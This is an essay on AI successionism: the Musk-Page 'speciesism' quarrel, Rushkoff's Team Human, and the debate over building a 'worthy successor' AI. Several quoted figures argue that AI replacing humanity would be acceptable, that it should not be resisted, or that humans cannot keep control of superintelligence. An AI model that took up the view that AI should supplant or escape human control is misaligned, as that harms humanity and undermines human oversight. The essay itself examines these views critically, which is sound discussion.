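# The pro-human opposition to AI succession

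## Elon Musk, Larry Page and the charge of "speciesism"

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should, or may rightly, succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. Its opponents call themselves pro-human, humanists or "Team Human". The best-known clash between the two sides is a private argument between Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Google co-founder Larry Page.

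Successionism is easy to confuse with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, perhaps by merging with machines. Transhumanists want humans, or descendants who develop from them, to live longer and have stronger minds, while a successionist can be content even if no human benefits.

The view also differs from the fear that AI will kill us by accident. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, explains that fear with an anthill: an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric project kills the ants there without malice. A very capable machine with goals unlike ours could destroy humanity in the same way, and people who worry about this regard it as a catastrophe. Successionists, by contrast, think the end of human pre-eminence might be a good outcome if the right kind of mind took over.

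"Speciesism" comes from animal ethics. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 while campaigning against experiments on animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It means giving a being less moral weight only because of its species, which Singer compared to racism. Singer asked for equal consideration of interests, which does not require equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting. He also never held that all lives are worth the same. People who bring the charge over AI accuse someone of putting humans before machines. They hold that a mind's substrate, the material it runs on, such as living cells or silicon chips, should not affect its moral weight.

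### Five accounts of one argument

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade when they fell out. Tegmark witnessed the argument and published the first account of it. Musk gave his own account on Fox News in April 2023, in an interview that Futurism (2023) quoted in part. Walter Isaacson (2023) published a third that September in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, which he adapted for TIME from his Musk biography. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), gave a fourth in December. The fifth is Musk's sworn testimony of April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI laboratory he co-founded. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, and Aaj TV, in *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, cover the relevant passages.

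| Account | Who is speaking | Date and place | What Page said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | A guest who heard the debate | 18 July 2015, Napa Valley | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution; Musk is "specieist" |
| Musk on Fox, in Futurism, April 2023 | Musk | No date; late talks at Page's house in Palo Alto | Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible; Musk is a "speciesist" |
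| Isaacson, September 2023 | A biographer who names no source for the exchange | 2013, Napa Valley | Machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution; Musk is a "specist" |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Reporters who interviewed two of the guests | July 2015, Napa Valley | Many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win; Musk is a "specieist" |
| Musk under oath, in Roytburg and Aaj TV, April 2026 | Musk | A meeting in 2015 | The end of humanity would be fine if AI survived; Musk is a "speciesist" |

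Tegmark gives the fullest account of what Page believed. At a party given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, Page argued over dinner that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails he and Musk began a debate that ran into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia, or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Metz and colleagues describe the same scene, which they place beside a fire pit and a swimming pool, and say Page spoke in a whisper because of a vocal cord ailment.

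Isaacson probably got the date wrong or combined two arguments. Tegmark gives an exact day, the Times reporters place the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party that same month, and Musk testified that it happened in 2015. But Musk also says he raised the subject with Page constantly, so an earlier argument in 2013 is plausible.

All five accounts include the insult, though the spelling varies, but only Musk's testimony has Page accepting extinction. Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Tegmark reports no such statement and describes Page as thinking the outcome is almost certain to be good. Isaacson's account is the closest to Musk's. In it, Musk warns that machines might make our species irrelevant or even extinct, and Page asks why it would matter if machines someday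 surpassed humans in intelligence, even consciousness. As Isaacson words it, Page's question is about humans being surpassed, not about their extinction.

Musk's own accounts in 2023 were milder too. In the Fox passage that Futurism quotes, he said he asked Page how they would make sure humanity was okay, and Page answered with the insult. A month later he told CNBC that Page had called him a "specist" for being "pro human consciousness instead of machine consciousness".

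Musk may have been recalling a separate conversation that nobody else heard. Even so, the most damning version of Page's view rests on Musk's word alone, given some eleven years after the event in a lawsuit where it helped his case. By then it was an "oft-told story", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). An oath deters lying, but it does much less to correct a memory that has sharpened with retelling.

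Page appears never to have given his side, and none of the five accounts includes a comment from him. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Wait, what did Elon say about Larry Page?* (2023) noted that he had not spoken publicly since 2015. The closest thing to evidence from Page himself is a remark about Musk's plan to settle Mars, made at a TED event and quoted by Fortune (2023). Page said that Musk wanted "to back up humanity", and called that "a worthy goal". This would be an odd remark from someone who doesn't mind whether humans survive, though Page may just have been polite about a friend.

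Tegmark is close to Musk. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology. In January 2015, six months before the party, Musk provided $10 million for AI safety grants that the institute would administer. The gift was announced by CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists Musk on the institute's scientific advisory board as of 2022. Musk's praise for Tegmark's book appears on the publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Life 3.0*, and he called Tegmark "a friend of mine" on CNBC.

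If anything, these ties make Tegmark's silence about extinction more significant, because a friend of Musk's who had heard Page shrug off human extinction would have had good reason to report it. Instead, Tegmark portrays Page warmly, as thoughtful, soft-spoken and possibly the most influential human ever to live.

### Page's argument and Musk's reply

Nobody recorded Page's case in full. Pieced together from the reports, it goes roughly like this:

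1. What a mind is made of has no bearing on its worth. If a machine could replicate consciousness, Page asks in Isaacson's version, why would that not be just as valuable?
2. Digital life is the next stage of evolution. Life ought to spread through the galaxy, and according to Tegmark, Page thought it could do so only in digital form.
3. Many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources, and the best will win.
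4. People should therefore let digital minds be free, and should not try to stop or enslave them.

The third step is weaker than it looks. In the Times report, Page predicts that the best *would* win, but his conclusion requires that the best *should* win, which doesn't follow from the prediction. In the same report, he also expects humans to merge with intelligent machines eventually, which is a transhumanist hope. The case for calling him a successionist in the full sense, content for humans to vanish, rests largely on the one sentence from the 2026 testimony.

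The first step also has a problem. It is about conscious machines, yet Page told Tegmark that machine consciousness was a red herring. The charge of speciesism depends on machine consciousness, because Singer's argument starts from the capacity to suffer. If digital minds feel nothing, Musk was not slighting anyone by preferring humans.

Musk's question about why Page was so confident was practical and didn't depend on a view about speciesism. A person who gives digital minds full moral weight can still ask for evidence that they won't wreck everything. According to Isaacson, Musk also said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that we should not let it go out. Page thought this sentimental. It is also a poor defence of humans in particular, because if consciousness is what makes the flicker precious, a conscious machine would preserve what matters.

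Musk also appeals to plain loyalty. In Isaacson's account, he answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) quotes him as saying on Fox, "I'm fully a speciesist." He does meet Page's challenge this way, since he denies that people need an excuse for siding with their own. The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended that position much more carefully.

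But Musk did not need to accept the charge of speciesism. Suppose Page was right that substrate doesn't matter and that digital minds deserve the same regard as people. Killing eight billion humans to make room for machines would then be as wrong as deleting eight billion comparable digital minds to make room for humans. To justify replacing humans, Page would have needed a further argument. He could have argued that digital minds would live so much more richly that they count for more than humans do, that only the total amount of good matters, whoever enjoys it, and machines would produce more of it from the same resources, or that whoever wins a competition deserves the prize.

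Other successionists, among them the writer Dan Faggella and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, have offered arguments for going beyond equality, but a person can reject speciesism without accepting any of them. The idea that greater intelligence entitles someone to what the less intelligent have fits especially badly with Singer's view, because it would also justify the factory farms and animal laboratories that Ryder and Singer used the word "speciesism" to condemn.

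### From DeepMind to the courtroom

If Isaacson dates the quarrel correctly, it explains why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, a London AI company in which he had invested $5 million. After learning of the planned purchase at the end of 2013, Musk and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to prevent it. At a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet for an hour-long Skype call with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". The sale went ahead, and news of it came in January 2014. If the quarrel took place in July 2015, as seems likelier, Musk had already decided that Page was the wrong person to control AI, and had already lost DeepMind to him, before Page called him a speciesist.

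That makes it harder to accept Musk's statement to the jury that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". The dates do fit. Metz and colleagues put Musk's dinner with Sam Altman, OpenAI's other leading founder, a few weeks after the party, and the founding of the lab in late 2015. The insult may have hurried Musk along, but it can hardly have been his whole reason, and he had given fuller ones before. He told CNBC in 2023 that Google had three-quarters of the world's AI talent, along with a lot of money and computers, and that the man in charge did not seem concerned about safety. He called the insult "the final straw", which implies that he already had other reasons. Isaacson writes that Musk hosted dinners on how to counter Google and took his worries to President Obama in May 2015, two months before the party as Tegmark dates it.

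Accounts also differ on why the friendship ended. The Times reporters write that the men stopped speaking soon after the party. According to Aaj TV, Musk testified that Page refused ever to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI. Fortune also attributes the break to Sutskever's recruitment. Page may have cut Musk off mainly over the hire and only secondarily over their disagreement about the fate of the species.

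OpenAI's lawyers told the jury about a different grievance. Musk's suit, filed in 2024, accused the company of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit and sought more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. Roytburg reports that William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, replied that Musk had "sour grapes" over losing a power struggle, all the more so because he now had his own for-profit AI company, xAI. Metz and colleagues had described such a struggle in 2023. Citing four people familiar with the matter, they wrote that Musk planned in late 2017 to take control of the lab from Altman and the other founders and combine it with Tesla, and that he quit when they pushed back. Musk testified that AI would be safe only if it was kept out of the hands of people trying to make money from it. Axios reports that he later acknowledged xAI is for-profit.

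Musk could have helped start OpenAI out of fear of Page and left because he couldn't run it, so the two stories are compatible. According to SecurityWeek, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The verdict of 18 May 2026 was based on the filing deadline and did not establish what Page had said or meant.

### Musk's record as a humanist

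Musk has kept the pro-human label. In a late 2023 post he set "extinctionists" against "humanists" and counted himself among the humanists. But he has long proposed to meet the danger from AI by changing humans. According to Isaacson, Musk's reasoning behind Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was that AI would be safer if it were an extension of each person's will, so people should connect their brains to it directly. In court Musk described the company's goal as "AI-human symbiosis". He had earlier said in a television interview that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI, and Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as insisting, "I'm still pro-humanity". These views are ordinary transhumanism, and someone who holds them can still oppose succession. However, if the Times' account is right, Page was predicting the same kind of merger by the pool.

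Musk's forecasts have grown more resigned. *The Silicon Man*, an essay in Arena, compares two of his posts. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role). In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be exactly that. The essayist reads this as surrender, finds it rather inspiring, and argues that building superintelligence could be what human life is for.

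The fullest statement of Musk's current view comes from a long interview in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison. Patel asked why a dangerous AI would not simply follow people to Mars. Musk said he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that "the important thing is consciousness." He expected humans to end up with less than 1% of all intelligence. As long as there was intelligence, "ideally" including human intelligence and consciousness, he thought that was a good thing. Patel then asked whether the mission of SpaceX was for AIs on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans. "Yeah," said Musk. "To be fair, I'm very pro-human." He wanted to ensure that "humans are along for the ride", but he thought it foolish to assume that they could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

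In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Musk does not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, and will be okay so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. The transcript supports much of this. "Ideally" is a weak commitment to human survival, and the "Yeah" came without hesitation.

As a summary, it is still too harsh. Musk immediately followed that "Yeah" with a commitment to keeping humans around, then spent much of the exchange explaining why an AI with the right aims would keep them too. He thinks xAI should build an AI whose purpose is to understand the universe. In his theory, it would be curious about where humanity is going, and wiping people out would sacrifice that knowledge for a minuscule increase in the number of robots. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the theory hopeless, partly because an AI that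 wants to know where humanity will go gets its easiest answer if humanity goes nowhere. But that objection to Musk's plan doesn't settle what Musk wants. Mowshowitz himself writes, "I wouldn't call him a successionist per se", because Musk would still prefer humans to survive. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes against the industry's visions of the future, goes further and denies that Musk is a humanist at all.

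A fair reading is that Musk wants humans to survive and intends to work for their survival, but would still see some good in a future without them. That puts him closer to Page than his testimony suggests. In 2015 he wanted to know why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. When Patel pressed him in 2026 on why Grok, xAI's model, would care about human consciousness, Musk said he could offer only probabilities, and that humans are at least "more interesting than rocks".

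## Douglas Rushkoff's Team Human

In a video for Big Think, Douglas Rushkoff, who teaches media theory at Queens College in New York, recalls being on a panel with a believer in the singularity, the predicted point at which machines overtake humans. The man argued that people should pass the torch of evolution to their digital successors, stay around as long as the computers needed someone to keep them running, and then fade away. Rushkoff objected that human beings are quirky and ambiguous and deserve a place in the digital future. The man replied that Rushkoff was only saying so because he was human, which is much the same accusation that Page made against Musk. Like Musk, Rushkoff accepted it, and he said he was on Team Human.

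He has told the story several times, and the exchange hardly changes, but he describes the other speaker differently. In the video the man is "a famous transhumanist". In Shareable's *Recap* of a January 2019 event in Palo Alto, he is a technologist, and Rushkoff's reply is the longer "guilty as charged, I'm on team human". At the Techonomy conference, in a talk also called *Team Human*, Rushkoff left out the panel and said he got this answer from "a singularity person like Kurzweil", meaning the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He refused to name the man at a New York event covered in MediaPost's *Douglas Rushkoff*, whose reporter presumed it was Kurzweil. Kurzweil is the obvious candidate, though "like Kurzweil" may describe a type of person, and Rushkoff's argument doesn't depend on the man's identity.

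Rushkoff calls his opponent a transhumanist, but a plan for people to fade into oblivion is successionism. He often conflates the two. At Techonomy, he described Kurzweil as telling people both to go extinct gracefully and to upload what they could of themselves, although uploading is a way of surviving.

### From a podcast to a manifesto

Rushkoff first used the name for a weekly podcast. In *Team Human* (2016), he announced it as a response to thousands of emails from readers of his previous book, who wanted advice on local currencies, worker ownership and cooperatives. He planned to interview people who knew the answers, including debt activists, a co-op organiser and a founder of Occupy Wall Street. He doesn't mention the panel in the announcement, but he already argues against people who think humanity should "pass the torch". He wrote that if we value people by their usefulness, we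 have lost before we begin, because machines will always be more useful. He called for solidarity "without shame or embarrassment".

The book *Team Human* grew out of Rushkoff's monologues on the show. It came out in January 2019 as 100 short numbered statements in 14 chapters. Its argument starts from cooperation. In passages printed by Shareable, Rushkoff writes that humans are defined less by their skill at hunting than by their capacity to communicate, trust and share. He says early humans made great personal sacrifices to help one another, even when they could expect nothing back, and punished anyone who broke the rules. He concludes that nobody can be fully human alone and that whatever separates people makes them less human. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, since people also cooperate to make war.

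Rushkoff argues that the things people invent to connect with one another end up keeping them apart. The astrophysicist Adam Frank summarises Rushkoff's history of media in Michigan Public's *'Team Human' Stresses That The Future Lies In Connection And Cooperation* (2019). Rulers first used writing to keep track of grain and property. When printing brought mass literacy, kings controlled the presses. The web let anyone publish, until a few companies took over the platforms.

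People then start to judge themselves and one another by the standards of machines. Rushkoff calls this "mechanomorphism", the reverse of anthropomorphism. Fair Observer's reviewer describes a vicious circle in which technology makes people feel and act less human, so they treat others as less human too. This connects the book to the panel, because someone who already measures people by speed and efficiency will find it natural that a faster and more efficient machine should replace them.

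Rushkoff's remedy is the book's last instruction, to "find the others". He wants readers to look up from their screens, join people who see the problem, and rebuild institutions together. He wants a renaissance, by which he means bringing old ideas back in a new setting. One is the medieval commons, where villagers grazed their animals on shared land to an agreed schedule and penalised anyone who cheated.

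### Money, and the market behind the machine

Money is one of the book's examples, and Rushkoff has continued to tell its history, most recently in *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop* (2026). In his account, Europeans in the late Middle Ages traded with local currencies that expired at the end of the day or lost value as the grain backing them rotted. People had no reason to hoard this money, so it circulated and ordinary people prospered. Kings felt threatened, outlawed it and made everyone borrow a central currency at interest. Because borrowers had to repay more than they received, the economy had to keep growing, first through colonies and now by extracting people's attention and data. Companies come to treat workers as a cost, and the stock market rewards layoffs. To reverse this, Rushkoff favours money designed to circulate, cooperatives, and businesses that fund their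 growth from their own profits.

Much of this is bad history. Rushkoff says King Philip the Fair of France sent the Knights Templar to kill people who used other money, but Philip is best known for destroying the Templars. European kings had been minting coins for centuries before the crusades. Interest also doesn't force an economy to grow, because lenders can spend what they collect and the same coins can pay off many debts.

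Rushkoff is more convincing about the present. At Techonomy he said Wall Street had called Twitter a failure for getting stuck at $2 billion a year in profit. That figure was actually revenue, and Twitter was losing money. But investors did punish the company for growing too slowly, and a platform under that pressure has a strong incentive to keep people scrolling.

Rushkoff therefore doesn't blame technology itself. He told the New York audience that technology wants nothing and that "there is a market expressing itself through technology". The same social network could serve its users if its owners didn't have to sell the users' attention. In *We Still Haven't Reached the Best Part of the Trip* (2022), he describes his manifesto as "not against digital technology at all".

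The market can't be the whole explanation, though. The kings in Rushkoff's own history controlled writing and printing without Wall Street, and *A Road to Nowhere*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, points out that China leads in using AI for social control. Rushkoff's real target seems to be concentrated power, which in his own country mostly takes the form of large companies. He also qualified his position when questioned. When Techonomy's host, David Kirkpatrick, asked whether he was an anti-capitalist, Rushkoff said he was against capitalism but "not against capital". Kirkpatrick then asked how anyone could oppose growth for Guatemala or Honduras, and Rushkoff agreed that developing countries should have help.

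### Why keep the humans?

On the panel, Rushkoff defended people by pointing to their oddities. His favourite example is that a person can enjoy a David Lynch film without understanding it. People can also live with paradox, without settling on yes or no. He says that engineers treat these oddities as noise, and that software removes them from singers' voices, but that they are the part that matters. He won't turn them into a definition of the human. In *Human After All*, a 2020 interview, he said that only AI people want him to give one, and that if he can't give them a metric, they will decide humanity doesn't deserve a place in their future.

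He is right to be suspicious of that test, but he comes close to setting one himself. If humans deserve a place because of their quirks and ambiguity, a machine with those traits would deserve one too, and a successionist could promise to build one. Rushkoff answers that a digital world is all yes or no, and therefore dead. But yes-or-no parts can together represent gradations, as they do in a digital photograph, and a language model weighs the probabilities of many possible next words. To exclude machines, he would have to show that none could *enjoy* being puzzled. That is a claim about consciousness, which he insists nobody understands. The test also fails newborns, who have no taste for paradox, and literal-minded adults who can't stand David Lynch, though they are worth no less than other people.

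Rushkoff has a better argument that doesn't depend on such a trait. In Palo Alto he cited Fred Rogers, the children's television host who told viewers they were fine just as they were. Rushkoff said that people have inherent value and don't have to earn it. On this view, we can love people's quirks the way parents love a child's oddities, which aren't their reason for keeping the child. "Guilty as charged" makes sense as an expression of that kind of loyalty.

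Rushkoff's argument won't persuade an outsider, who can still ask why inherent value should stop at humans. But he asks for so little that even a person who thinks conscious machines would matter just as much as people can agree to it. He says in the Big Think video that Team Human is against nobody except "those who want to get rid of the humans", and that humans deserve *a* place.

Two more of his arguments don't depend on quirks. He says we shouldn't get rid of ourselves until we understand what we are. This is sensible caution about an irreversible step, though it would lose its force if science explained the mind. He also argues that wanting to transcend humanity makes it easier to mistreat actual people, such as the children sent underground to dig metals for phones. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that mine owners or phone buyers want to transcend humanity.

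Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, is a harder opponent for Rushkoff than the man on the panel because he wants to keep humans and improve them. Fuller and Rushkoff had appeared together in August 2015 at an IBM event that Rushkoff hosted, part of which became Team Human's *Ep. 53*. Fuller later came on the podcast to explain how transhumanist projects differ from posthumanist ones. According to the notes for *Ep. 56 Professor Steve Fuller*, Rushkoff opened by arguing that collaboration is the cornerstone of evolution. The two then found common ground in asking whether longer, faster and stronger lives would serve humanity or only worsen inequality, injustice and environmental damage.

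That is a question about who benefits, and a transhumanist could answer it by sharing the enhancements fairly. Rushkoff has since raised an objection that fair sharing wouldn't answer. In his May 2026 essay *Navigating the Swirl*, he writes that life is precious partly because it is short, and that people who expected to live 10,000 years would be too afraid of accidents to go outside. That prediction is doubtful, because young people have more years to lose than old people and yet take more risks.

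### "But how, exactly?"

Literary Hub's *What The Reviewers Say* rates the book's reception as mixed. Frank thought it important and admired its account of how digital technology went wrong. Fair Observer's reviewer, who disclosed that the book cites a paper he wrote with his wife, agreed with nearly all of it. Publishers Weekly (2018) was the harshest, calling it a "scattershot jeremiad" built on free association. The review's best example was Rushkoff's suggestion that politicians demand border walls because computer code is made of ones and zeros. In the Wall Street Journal, Steven Poole found Rushkoff convincing on cooperation but short of counterexamples. He responded to the idea that cooperation would get us out of the mess by asking, "But how, exactly?" The Free Beacon's reviewer likewise found real insights in the book but thought its remedies lacked content.

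Rushkoff doesn't seem to have answered these reviews directly, but he has conceded much of their criticism. In the 2020 interview he said that the book is "not an activist blueprint" and is in some ways "pathetically naïve or simplistic". He meant it to affect readers at a stage before activism, and described it as a media virus and a piece of "neurolinguistic reprogramming". The last description is awkward because at Techonomy he had listed neurolinguistic programming among the tricks that platforms use to manipulate people.

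More recently, in *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism* (2026), Rushkoff has defended having no plan. He argues that strategy is often a way of avoiding the person in front of you, and recommends learning the names of the ten people who sleep nearest to you and borrowing a neighbour's drill. These habits may well improve neighbourhoods, but it is hard to see how they would restrain the companies he is worried about.

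### Billionaires and AI

Those companies' owners became the subject of his next book on the theme, *Survival of the Richest* (2022), which grew out of an invitation to speak at an exclusive resort. In his TED talk, *How to be "Team Human" in the Digital Future*, Rushkoff recalls expecting a large audience but meeting five men around a small table who wanted to talk about surviving a collapse. He told Techonomy that billionaires like these hope to make enough money to insulate themselves, in places such as Alaska and New Zealand, from the world they are creating by making it.

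Rushkoff sees bunkers and uploaded minds as products of the same urge to escape, and in *Team Human* he had already called transhumanism an "evacuation plan". But a man with a bunker in New Zealand wants to outlive everyone else, not hand the world over to machines. Rushkoff has good reason to object to both attitudes, but an argument against abandoning other people doesn't refute someone who sincerely believes that machines would be worthier heirs.

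Rushkoff's opinion of AI has shifted more than once. At Techonomy he compared it to the final opponent in a video game, which beats you because somebody designed the game that way. Later, in Keen On's *AI as Dumb Waiter 2.0*, he compared it to Thomas Jefferson's dumb waiter, which looked automatic but relied on hidden slave labour, as AI relies on largely unseen workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. He suggested that slowing AI down might be the most revolutionary option. In *Douglas Rushkoff on being the intellectual dominatrix of billionaire tech bros* (November 2025), Bell and Chaplin called his podcast required listening for AI sceptics.

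In *The Internet Felt Like This in 1994* (2026), Rushkoff describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort thousands of his old files and rebuild his website. The job took about five hours instead of perhaps a month and cost just under five dollars. He then went to a hackathon where activists built tools such as a bulletin board for giving away unneeded things, and he wondered whether AI might still serve mutual aid. But he was frightened by who controlled it. He wrote that he was less afraid of a rogue AI than of a rogue president or "a dozen rogue tech billionaires using AI", and he named Larry Ellison of Oracle as the scariest.

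In June he denied being against AI, saying it could organise his files but shouldn't write a novel or a love letter. Some months earlier he had found invented quotations attributed to him in the proofs of a book about truth in the age of AI. By September he was harsher, calling AI "the new face on crypto" and saying it had become the new space race "without a demonstrated function". His own website is evidence that AI does have a function. He also emphasised that AI companies and cryptocurrency traders both count in "tokens", but the word means a fragment of text in AI and a digital asset in cryptocurrency.

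Through all these changes, Rushkoff has continued to believe that the danger comes from people using machines against other people. That makes him an uncertain ally for anyone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control.

### Whose team?

Other people have taken up the slogan, including some whose politics Rushkoff detests. Émile Torres sets Team Human against "Team Posthuman". Musk already called himself pro-human, and Rushkoff says Musk has also claimed to be on Team Human. Rushkoff insists that Musk means something else by it. For Rushkoff, Team Human "is actual humans, not an idea", by which he means people alive now, with jobs to lose and families to support. Three weeks earlier he had attacked Musk for shutting down USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and cited estimates that the cuts would kill millions.

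However, politics alone can't exclude anyone from Team Human. In 2020 Rushkoff said that "the others" he wanted people to find had once meant fellow users of psychedelics, but now included kids in Make America Great Again hats. He argued that if we want those kids to see Mexican immigrants as human, we have to see the kids as human too. By that rule Musk is also on Team Human, even if Rushkoff objects, but the rule doesn't make him the team's spokesman.

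## The case against building a "worthy successor"

In September 2025 Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, spoke to a mostly hostile audience at an invitation-only symposium in New York. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told them. The organiser, Dan Faggella, called him a brave man for coming. Sigal Samuel reported the exchange in May 2026 in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*.

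The symposium was about how to build a "worthy successor", Faggella's term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humans should want it to take over the future. Carson defended a future in which AI remains a tool, which Faggella had already set aside. Before an earlier symposium, Faggella told a WIRED reporter, in a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that he was not interested in artificial general intelligence "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". He could agree with Carson that AI *can* remain a tool and still think that keeping it one would be a waste, so a critic has to show what is wrong with wanting a successor.

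### The argument for a successor

On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, Faggella asks researchers "what's after man" and how to build a worthy successor. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), he is among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though his position allows for a digital species to replace us.

Faggella argues that nothing would be good or bad in a universe where nobody felt anything, so consciousness is what matters. In his view, humanity matters because it carries consciousness, but something else might carry it further. In October 2025, David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about people who think this way, calling them "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes Faggella telling Price that the "eternal locus of all moral value" will not be opposable thumbs.

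Later minds might also achieve good things that people can't imagine. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers whether there could be beings whose capacities exceed ours by as much and who deserve a higher kind of moral consideration. The history of evolution gives the idea some force. If the small mammals that lived among the dinosaurs had halted evolution to protect their own kind, there would have been no music or science. A successionist can ask why people who are glad that nothing stopped the process then should want to stop it now.

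Richard Sutton adds that succession is coming anyway. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In September 2025 he gave Patel four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

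Sutton thinks people should be proud of this. In his history of the universe, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how their own minds work, whereas a designed mind could be understood and deliberately changed. He says we can choose whether to celebrate such minds as our offspring or recoil from them. In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, he recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Price that if humans were holding the universe back, he thought their extinction "would be OK".

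Sutton's forecast is less certain than he makes it sound. Countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals even though there was no world government, so the lack of one doesn't make every technology unstoppable, although AI would be much harder to give up than refrigerants. The cleverest people are rarely the most powerful. And he predicts succession to AI *or* to humans augmented by AI, so a future run by augmented humans would fulfil his forecast.

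Some people reach successionism without any forecast, through total utilitarianism, on the grounds that machines might produce more good from the same resources. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against the theory, describes a compromise from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the remaining 0.01%. The article treats this offer as sinister because it shows whom a utilitarian would choose if forced. But the offer is also a problem for successionists. If humanity could live well on a ten-thousandth of the cosmos's resources, then even an enormous value in digital minds gives very little reason to get rid of people.

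### Whose point of view?

Sutton asked Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, drawing on the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Bernard Williams, who wrote "The Human Prejudice" (2006). If they are right, the universe has no point of view to take. People can then value humanity above all else without claiming that it matters most to the universe, and wanting it to survive isn't a mistake by some cosmic standard.

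Successionists can correctly answer that a conscious machine would be someone too, that its pleasures would have value to it, and that there might be trillions of such machines. So Samuel's premise can't be used to dismiss the interests of machines. But this isn't enough to support Faggella's view that humans should give way to goods they may be unable even to recognise. If those goods have value only to the machines that enjoy them, it is hard to see why we should give up our own future to bring them about.

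The more serious objection is that if humans may favour humans simply because they matter more to us, a white supremacist can say the same about white people. Williams considered this comparison and observed that racists rarely rely on "because he's white" alone. They also claim, falsely, that other races are less intelligent or less honest. But people will rescue a stranger "because she's a human being" and feel no need to add another reason.

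That describes most racists, but some drop the false claims and appeal to loyalty alone. To answer them, Samuel needs a limit on what loyalty allows. A mother may carry her own child out of a fire before the neighbour's child, but she may not take a kidney from the neighbour's child to give to her own. Racial domination is like taking the kidney, because it deprives existing people of things they have a right to. Deciding not to build a successor deprives no one, since the machines that would have benefited never exist. Samuel's argument against building such machines therefore doesn't excuse racism. If conscious machines already existed, loyalty to humans would not justify cruelty to them, and someone who dismissed them as "only machines" would sound much like the racist.

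Samuel also denies that an evolutionary trend can create a duty, and she and Sutton discussed whether the less intelligent should accept losing. Sutton's four-part argument, like Page's forecast, shows at most that the less intelligent *will* lose, and people reasonably resist many things that will eventually happen, including their own deaths.

Sutton's appeal to humility is stronger. He warned Patel against the entitled feeling that "we are here first" and said he was open to change because humanity's record was far from perfect. Patel replied that a Russian under the tsar could also have wanted change, but should have asked what kind before supporting it. Sutton then conceded that people should try to make the future good, and that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his statement two years earlier, quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity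 Survive AI?* (2024), that "we should not resist succession", since people who are told not to resist have little choice.

### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had already made force the central issue. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he writes that he can imagine futures in which he would take Page's side in the quarrel with Musk. In one, robots and cyborgs with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, make art that we couldn't follow, and remember humans fondly. By contrast, he also describes a future in which a machine designed to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving nothing conscious.

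Alexander bases his conditions for an acceptable successor on the difference between these futures. The successor should be conscious, consist of distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and care about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect any of this to come automatically with intelligence. Even a paperclip machine would study physics to make better machines, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

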